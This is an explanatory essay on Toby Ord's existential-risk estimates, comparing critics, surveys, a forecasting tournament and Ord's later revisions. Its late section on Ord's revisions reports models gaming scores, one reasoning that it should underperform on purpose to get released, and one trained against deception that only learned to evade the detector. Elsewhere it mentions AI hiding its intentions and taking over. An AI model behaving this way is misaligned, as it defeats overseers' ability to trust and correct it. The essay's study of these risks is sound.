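Ord has several reasons for putting soon risks first. They have to be dealt with early, while people will still have time to work on later risks. Later risks will also probably receive more resources, as humanity grows richer and more people understand the danger. And it is easier to see what would help against a nearer threat. Suddenness and sharpness matter because they give the public and politicians less opportunity to react, and a risk that society will notice and address anyway needs less extra work now.

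The case for early action on AI has become much stronger since 2020. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from about three to a hundred years, and he told Wiblin it extends beyond a hundred. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5.

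Even a fairly small chance that transformative AI arrives early can matter a lot. Suppose the world would spend ten times as much on AI safety before transformative AI if it arrived after more than five years rather than sooner. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would do ten times as much good in the early case. Ord gives the early case only a 20% chance, but it would account for about 70% of the dollar's expected value. This assumes the dollar would be equally useful in both cases, apart from the difference in total spending.

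Ord recommends that governments hedge more against transformative AI arriving early, but he doesn't want everyone to drop slower projects. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years, a book or institution that takes five years to have an effect loses only about a fifth of its expected value. It may still be the best option if it could do several times as much good as a quicker project. He therefore favours having different people across the field prepare for different dates.

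Whether AI is also sudden and sharp depends on how it develops. Ord thinks that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, will probably not cause an explosive rise in intelligence. But he told Wiblin that it could still deprive society of warning shots, the smaller failures that would otherwise lead to regulation. People learned to manage cars and guns by first living with weaker versions, but AI might skip that stage if it made five years of progress in one year. Ord expects gradual progress to give more warning, because leaders would be able to see the danger in systems that already existed. However, the book also argues that a misaligned system would hide its intentions, so even gradual progress might not give clear warnings.

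Engineered pandemics could also come soon, as more people gain the tools to make pathogens. They would be sudden, since a disease can cross the world before anyone has a vaccine. They are less clearly sharp, because pathogens have already leaked from laboratories and Covid-19 was a very large warning. Ord noted in *The Precipice Revisited* that Covid-19 exposed weaknesses in global institutions but also spurred innovation in vaccines. An attack with an engineered pathogen could still be far worse than any of these events.

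Nuclear war could begin today and do most of its direct damage within hours, so the risk is both soon and sudden. The world has had warnings, though mostly near misses. After struggling to communicate during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set up a direct line between their governments. But nobody has seen a small nuclear winter that would show what a large one might do. Ord thinks the chance of nuclear war has risen since the book was published, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

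Climate change deserves the least extra weight on these grounds. Warming takes decades, and floods, heatwaves and crop failures provide repeated warnings. In his later talk, Ord also describes the risk as falling, thanks to progress on emissions and a better understanding of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. However, he dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, so the deadline for action could come long before the damage.

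### Risk factors and broad work

A list of separate dangers can miss what Ord calls risk factors, problems that make several of those dangers worse. He measures a risk factor by comparing the total existential risk in the world as it is with the total if the factor disappeared.

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He guesses that ruling it out for the next century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. Since he puts the total at 1 in 6, that tenth is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. This is roughly 17 times his estimate for nuclear war as a direct risk, and half his estimate for engineered pandemics. Without such wars, countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord pointed out that a great-power war led to the atomic bomb and that rivalry between great powers then drove the nuclear build-up of the Cold War.

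Climate change may also matter more as a risk factor than as a direct risk. Ord's very rough estimate is 0.1% to 1% for the former, compared with 0.1% for the latter. A century of disputes over emissions would use up attention and goodwill that governments need for other dangers. Warming might also make pandemics more likely. Mass unemployment caused by AI is another possible factor. Ord told Fitch that it might lead to extreme new ideologies and tension between countries.

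These figures cannot simply be added to the portfolio as new rows, because they overlap with the direct risks and with one another. Preventing great-power war would reduce the risk from nuclear war, and perhaps from AI, so adding all three would count some of the same futures twice. The figures can still show that a problem is worth considering. Ord observed that people concerned about existential risk tend to admire someone who works on asteroids more than someone who works on US–China relations, although he estimates that the second problem is much larger.

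Ord also called this way of thinking dangerous. Almost anything good for society, such as better education, might slightly reduce existential risk, so people could use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to do. Much of that broad work already has many supporters, while targeted work on a particular risk may have very few. Suppose the world spends 100 times as much on preventing great-power war as on preventing engineered pandemics. Pandemics are twice as large a risk by Ord's estimates, so if both problems were equally tractable, an extra dollar spent on preventing pandemics would do about 200 times as much good.

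The Red Team critics wanted more broad work, specifically to make humanity better able to survive and recover from any disaster, for example by protecting supplies of food, water and medicine. Once humanity reached an acceptable level of resilience, the world could concentrate on particular risks. Greater resilience would help against some unforeseen dangers, which receive 18% of the portfolio above but have no obvious projects to fund. It would do less about AI, because emergency food could keep people alive after a nuclear war but would not help them regain control from a hostile AI system.

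### Weighing the tests together

The critics found most of these ideas sensible individually, but complained that Ord never explains how to combine them. They imagined one person arguing that AI should come first because it is the largest risk and is likely to come without warning. Another argues for nuclear war because it could happen sooner and would leave humanity more vulnerable to other risks. Without agreed weights, either person, or an industry lobby, can emphasise the tests that favour the answer they already prefer.

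Ord's method resolves part of this dispute. He measures risk factors in the same units as direct risks, so the second person can count the wider harm from war. But the total contribution of great-power war is 1 in 60, a sixth of the risk from AI, so the case for putting war first has to rest on tractability, neglectedness or timing.

Timing is harder to weigh, but it does not need a separate score. Ord favours soon, sudden and sharp risks mostly because he expects later or more visible dangers to receive more resources, or people to understand them better when they are closer. These predictions concern neglectedness and tractability, so someone could estimate how much the world will spend on each risk before it arrives and how useful work done now would be, then include those estimates in the three-factor product.

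This approach could still count the same response twice. Ord's probabilities already allow for a response to each danger, and that response is probably largest for dangers that develop slowly and give warnings. Using his figure for climate change and then giving the problem less weight because governments will respond may therefore understate its priority. A consistent calculation would start from each danger's risk under business as usual, but Ord gives that figure only for the total risk.

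## How critics, surveys and Ord have judged the estimates

Most of the criticism of Ord's table concerns unaligned AI and engineered pandemics, which together make up about 70% of the simple sum of the risks. Some critics have published much lower estimates for both. Surveys of experts and forecasters have produced figures both above and below Ord's, though few used quite the same question. Ord has since changed his mind about several of the risks but has not given new numbers for them.

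### Rival estimates

James Fodor, a member of the effective altruism movement, published some of the lowest estimates in 2020. He split each catastrophe into steps, gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them. For AI he got

50% (AI outperforms people at nearly everything this century) × 10% (it is able to take over) × 10% (it has a reason to) × 10% (it causes extinction or keeps control permanently) = 0.05%

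Fodor's estimate is 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's. Both put the chance of developing advanced AI at about 50%, so they disagree almost entirely about what happens afterwards. Ord put the chance of then losing control at 20%, while the probabilities of Fodor's last three steps multiply to 0.1%.

Fodor doubts that intelligence alone brings power. Human power has grown enormously over the past 10,000 years through cooperation and accumulated knowledge, although human intelligence has hardly changed. Hitler and Stalin, two of Ord's examples, took over existing governments and relied on a personal loyalty that a program without a body might struggle to win. Fodor also thinks Ord assumes an AI that maximizes its reward, whereas people often settle for a good enough outcome. An AI that took over might later change its aims, so humanity's loss of control need not be permanent.

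Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the same method and got very different results. He put the chance of a single AI system taking over at about 1%, but thought it more likely that many AI systems would seek power and coordinate to get it. For that route he multiplied 80% (AI of this kind arrives) by 10% (the systems seek and seize power) and 99% (the loss is permanent), which gives about 8%, close to Ord's estimate. A chain of steps covers only one route to disaster, so the result depends heavily on which route the forecaster has in mind. Small disagreements about each step also compound. If each of Fodor's three 10% steps were 30%, his total would be 27 times higher, at about 1.4%.

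Fodor's estimate for engineered pandemics has five steps:

1% (a pathogen that could cause extinction is biologically possible) × 10% (people become able to make it this century) × 20% (someone makes and releases it) × 10% (public health measures fail) × 10% (medicine fails) = 0.0002%

This is 1 in 500,000, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's figure. Fodor assumes that humanity could recover from about 7,000 survivors, so the disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people. The deadliest known strain of Ebola kills about 90% of those it infects. Fodor also argues that changing one trait of a germ tends to affect others. Ord describes an experiment that made a strain of bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and mentions that the strain kills about 60% of infected people. Fodor notes that none of the six ferrets infected through the air died. He adds that a weapon-maker would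 need to test the germ on many people without anyone noticing.

These are good reasons to think that extinction by disease would be very difficult. But Ord's estimate also covers an unrecoverable collapse, which might require far fewer deaths. Fodor thinks such a collapse is unlikely too, since population losses of up to 90% in sixteenth-century Mesoamerica did not end civilisation there. The result also depends heavily on the first step, a 1% chance that such a pathogen is possible at all, and little evidence supports so low a figure.

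Fodor's other main objection is that biotechnology helps defenders as well as attackers. Ord partly agreed in his 2024 talk. He was excited about air filters, germicidal ultraviolet light, and machines that read all the genetic material in a sample, which could detect an unknown germ before anyone has symptoms. These technologies would work against both natural and engineered diseases, and attackers could do little with them. But he also expected language models to help more people make dangerous pathogens.

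Ben Garfinkel, who worked with Ord at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put the risk from AI over the next century at 0.1% to 1%. He had once accepted something like 1% to 10%, but became less convinced by the classic arguments that a highly capable AI would seize control. AI was the only estimate in Ord's table that he meaningfully disagreed with, though he would probably also have lowered the other anthropogenic risks. He thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and noted that societies had recovered from the Bronze Age collapse and the fall of Rome.

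If Garfinkel's figure of 1% or less replaced Ord's for AI and the other rows stayed the same, engineered pandemics and unforeseen anthropogenic risks would tie for first place in the table. The total would fall from about 18% to between 9% and 10%, assuming the risks are independent. Garfinkel still considered a risk of 0.1% to 1% more than enough to justify a lot of work on AI.

A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* argued that if engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers each had a 3% chance of destroying humanity's potential, one might expect to have seen more cases in which they killed, say, a tenth of the population. Others replied that the technologies are too new for their smaller disasters to have happened yet. Some dangers may also have no smaller versions. For example, an AI able and willing to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill everyone.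 This reply works better for AI than for pandemics, since pathogens vary widely in how many people they kill.

In the essay, Aird worried that readers would anchor too strongly on Ord's numbers. He had moved his own estimates towards Ord's simply because Ord had thought about the subject for so long. If later estimates cluster around 10%, this may partly reflect Ord's influence. Aird therefore wanted people to publish the estimates they would have given before hearing anyone else's, and he created his database partly to give readers more than one number to start from.

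### The reviews and the doubt about forecasting

In *Defending the far future*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow praised the book's range and writing but objected that readers have to take many of Ord's claims on trust. He also feared that a focus on existential risk would distract people from disasters short of extinction, and found it "small comfort" that 20°C of warming probably wouldn't wipe out humanity. Finally, he thought Ord was too timid about AI. Ord had argued that a few rogue developers could defeat a ban on a dangerous technology. Sparrow replied that they could defeat regulation too whenever it threatened profits or national interests, which is when regulation matters most.

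Ord's position on bans has since moved towards Sparrow's. Wiblin (2026) reports that Ord now favours a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society found a compelling reason to lift it. Ord thinks inspections, chips that report their location, or matched cuts in computing power could be used to verify such an agreement. His estimate of the risk may not have changed, since he had become more hopeful that governments could enforce a stricter policy.

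The philosopher Theron Pummer raised an ethical question that affects the ranking. Some philosophers think it is bad to create people with miserable lives but not good to create people with happy ones. On this view, humanity's peaceful extinction might not be a tragedy, while a permanent dystopia would be terrible. Pummer thinks dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of other risks, so someone who holds this view about creating people has an extra reason to rank AI above engineered pandemics. Ord answers that people should keep their options open while they are unsure about ethics, since extinction can't be undone. Pummer replied that survival could also lock humanity into a very bad future.

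Several critics doubt that anyone can put useful probabilities on events like these. Pummer observed that a more sceptical approach to unprecedented dangers could produce a total risk of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 6. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in his blog series "Exaggerating the Risks" that Ord and others have published figures well above what their evidence supports. Among other estimates, he criticises Ord's figure for climate change, which rests mostly on what scientists might have missed. Thorstad thinks that failing to rule out disaster is not enough to justify a particular number.

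Forecasts are usually checked in bulk: if forecasters give many different events a 10% chance, about a tenth of them should happen. Most of Ord's estimates cannot be checked this way, because his table has only a dozen or so rows, most of the risks are tiny, and a catastrophe would leave few people to check the forecasts. His record on other questions would be some evidence of his judgement, but it might not carry over to dangers that have never occurred.

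AI forecasts show the problem especially clearly. Researchers were far too optimistic about progress in the 1950s and 1960s, and again in the 1980s. In the 2016 survey that Ord cited, specialists put even odds on AI outperforming people at every task by 2061. Fodor noted that participants who were asked about every occupation instead put the date at 2138. That a change of wording made such a large difference suggests that many participants had no settled view.

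This is a strong argument against treating 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't support a very low figure, because people who can't tell when advanced AI will arrive can't rule out that it will arrive soon. Ord accepts that the evidence is thin but thinks people still have to act on it. He told Wiblin that uncertainty does not entitle governments to choose the most convenient date for advanced AI.

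### What surveys and a forecasting tournament found

The table compares Ord's estimates with those from a tournament and two surveys to show how unusual his are.

| Group | Outcome | Period | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years from 2020 | 10% (his own figure) |
| Tournament superforecasters | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
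| Tournament AI experts | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from any cause | 100 years from 2020 | 17% (his own figure) |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | By 2100 | 25% |

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and published the results in 2023. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records of predicting world events over shorter periods, and 80 experts, mostly on particular risks. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and then revised them. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%.

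These figures are well below Ord's, but they cover only extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. An AI that took control and kept people alive would count toward Ord's 10% but not toward the tournament's results. Answers also varied enormously around the medians. The middle 90% of answers about extinction from AI ran from roughly one in a million to 37%, even excluding seven people who answered zero.

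In 2025 the institute checked some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, were further off. This is a reason to give their 0.38% estimate less weight, to the extent that they based it on advanced AI being far away. But nothing that has happened so far can show whether they were wrong about what such AI would do.

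In the survey closest to Ord's question, conducted in autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Different groups received slightly different questions about risk. One version asked for the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within the next 100 years. The median was 5% and the mean 14.4%, on either side of Ord's 10% for unaligned AI. However, this question isn't limited to unaligned AI and could include deliberate misuse, which may not belong in Ord's category. Another version, with no time limit, specifically mentioned people failing to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. A risk that sounds more specific should not receive a higher estimate unless the time limit or the choice of respondents made the difference,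 so the wording probably affected the results.

The group most closely involved was also the most worried. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed prospective attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

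The question covered every cause, so these answers are best compared with Ord's total of 1 in 6 rather than his 1 in 10 for AI. Even by that comparison, the safety leaders were more pessimistic than Ord, although their estimates covered a period about 25 years shorter. Some respondents noted that permanent disempowerment need not be an existential catastrophe, for example if AI systems ran the world according to human values. Ord would agree in at least some such cases, so the survey estimates may include futures that he would not count as existential catastrophes.

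The sample also biases the result upwards. People who think the risk is small seldom make a career of reducing it, and critics of the survey objected that the invitations favoured one group within AI safety. Aird's worry about anchoring applies most strongly here, since many people in the field have told Ord that they joined it after reading *The Precipice*. The survey is good evidence of what a leading part of the field believes, but it can't independently support Ord's estimate.

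Respondents to the same survey gave different AI risks different priority. Of the 59, 43 wanted "more" or "much more" effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 wanted more effort on this risk, while those who expected it later wanted less.

### Ord's own revisions

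In February 2024, nearly four years after the book came out, Ord reviewed how the main risks had changed. He judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new probabilities because he had rounded the originals, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none of the risks had changed by that much. Rounding this coarse could hide fairly large changes, such as a rise in AI risk from 10% to 20%.

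Ord's reasons on climate were the most precise. The world was no longer on the worst of the four standard emissions paths and was heading somewhere between the two lowest. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming less likely. Ord noted that people had reduced the danger by cutting emissions, whereas the research showed that part of the danger had been smaller all along.

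Besides the invasion of Ukraine, he cited the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on reducing nuclear risk, had also left the field. Scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines within a year, compared with the previous record of ten years, but governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

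Ord saw three main changes in AI. The first was the rise of language models, which had good and bad effects. When he wrote the book, the leading systems learned to win games by trial and error, which taught them nothing about human values. Language models learn by predicting human writing, so they pick up a great deal about what people value, though it is harder to make those values guide what they do. They also didn't pursue goals of their own by default, so his chapter's central scenario no longer applied directly. Developers might be able to use safe language models to help control more dangerous systems. Ord also thought that learning from human text might keep the models near human level, at least for a while. But language models needed so much computing power that once-cautious laboratories came to depend on large companies that wanted products quickly.

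The second change was racing between AI companies, which Ord considered plainly bad. In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened some of its users, and Google merged its two AI laboratories to compete. Ord feared that rivalry between such large companies would lead to riskier releases and make it harder for a laboratory to stop if it thought its systems were becoming too dangerous.

The third change was that governments had begun to take the danger seriously, which he counted as good news. Within about 16 months, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, leading AI scientists had warned publicly of extinction, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Britain and the United States had also set up AI safety institutes.

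Some of the good news about language models didn't last. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said that the systems had become "more like agents again". Companies had returned to trial-and-error training, now applied to language models, because it helped the models go beyond human level at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The models also learned to look for ways to score well without doing what people wanted. In one set of tests, a model reasoned that it should do badly on purpose because a high score might stop its developers from releasing it. Ord also described an OpenAI experiment that trained a model not to deceive people. The researchers' detector eventually found no deception, but the model had only learned to avoid getting caught.

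Ord called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative now", and said that AI posed the greatest risk, especially this decade. But he said people should respect the experts who think the danger is overblown, and that aligning AI with human values might turn out to be fairly easy. He listed four ways AI could lead to disaster: a misaligned system takes over, people use AI to seize power, AI helps someone build a weapon such as an engineered virus, or humanity gradually loses control to machines that outcompete it. He didn't know which was the most dangerous. The book's 1 in 10 may cover only some of these, so even a new figure would be hard to compare with it unless Ord said what the new one included.

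In July 2026, Ord said in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong* that AI was improving itself more gradually than earlier theorists had imagined, with people still involved, and that this looked "somewhat safer". But he also said that faster progress could leave safety research behind, and that a misaligned system might pass its goals on to the systems it helped build. Faster progress could also put one company years ahead of the rest, which would encourage racing and concentrate power. Ord's 2020 probability for unaligned AI is still his latest known estimate of that risk.

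His newer forecasts of when AI will arrive do allow a rough calculation. By his 2026 timelines, there is about a 90% chance of transformative AI within a century. Combined with the 20% chance of losing control that he used in 2020, this would give

90% × 20% = 18%

and would raise the total risk to about 25% if the other rows stayed the same and the risks were independent. This is only an illustration, and Ord has not endorsed it. The 50% in his original calculation was for AI more intelligent than humanity, which is not the same threshold as transformative AI. The chance of losing control may also have changed since 2020. To keep the AI estimate at 10%, it would have to be about 11%, roughly half of what he thought when he wrote the book.
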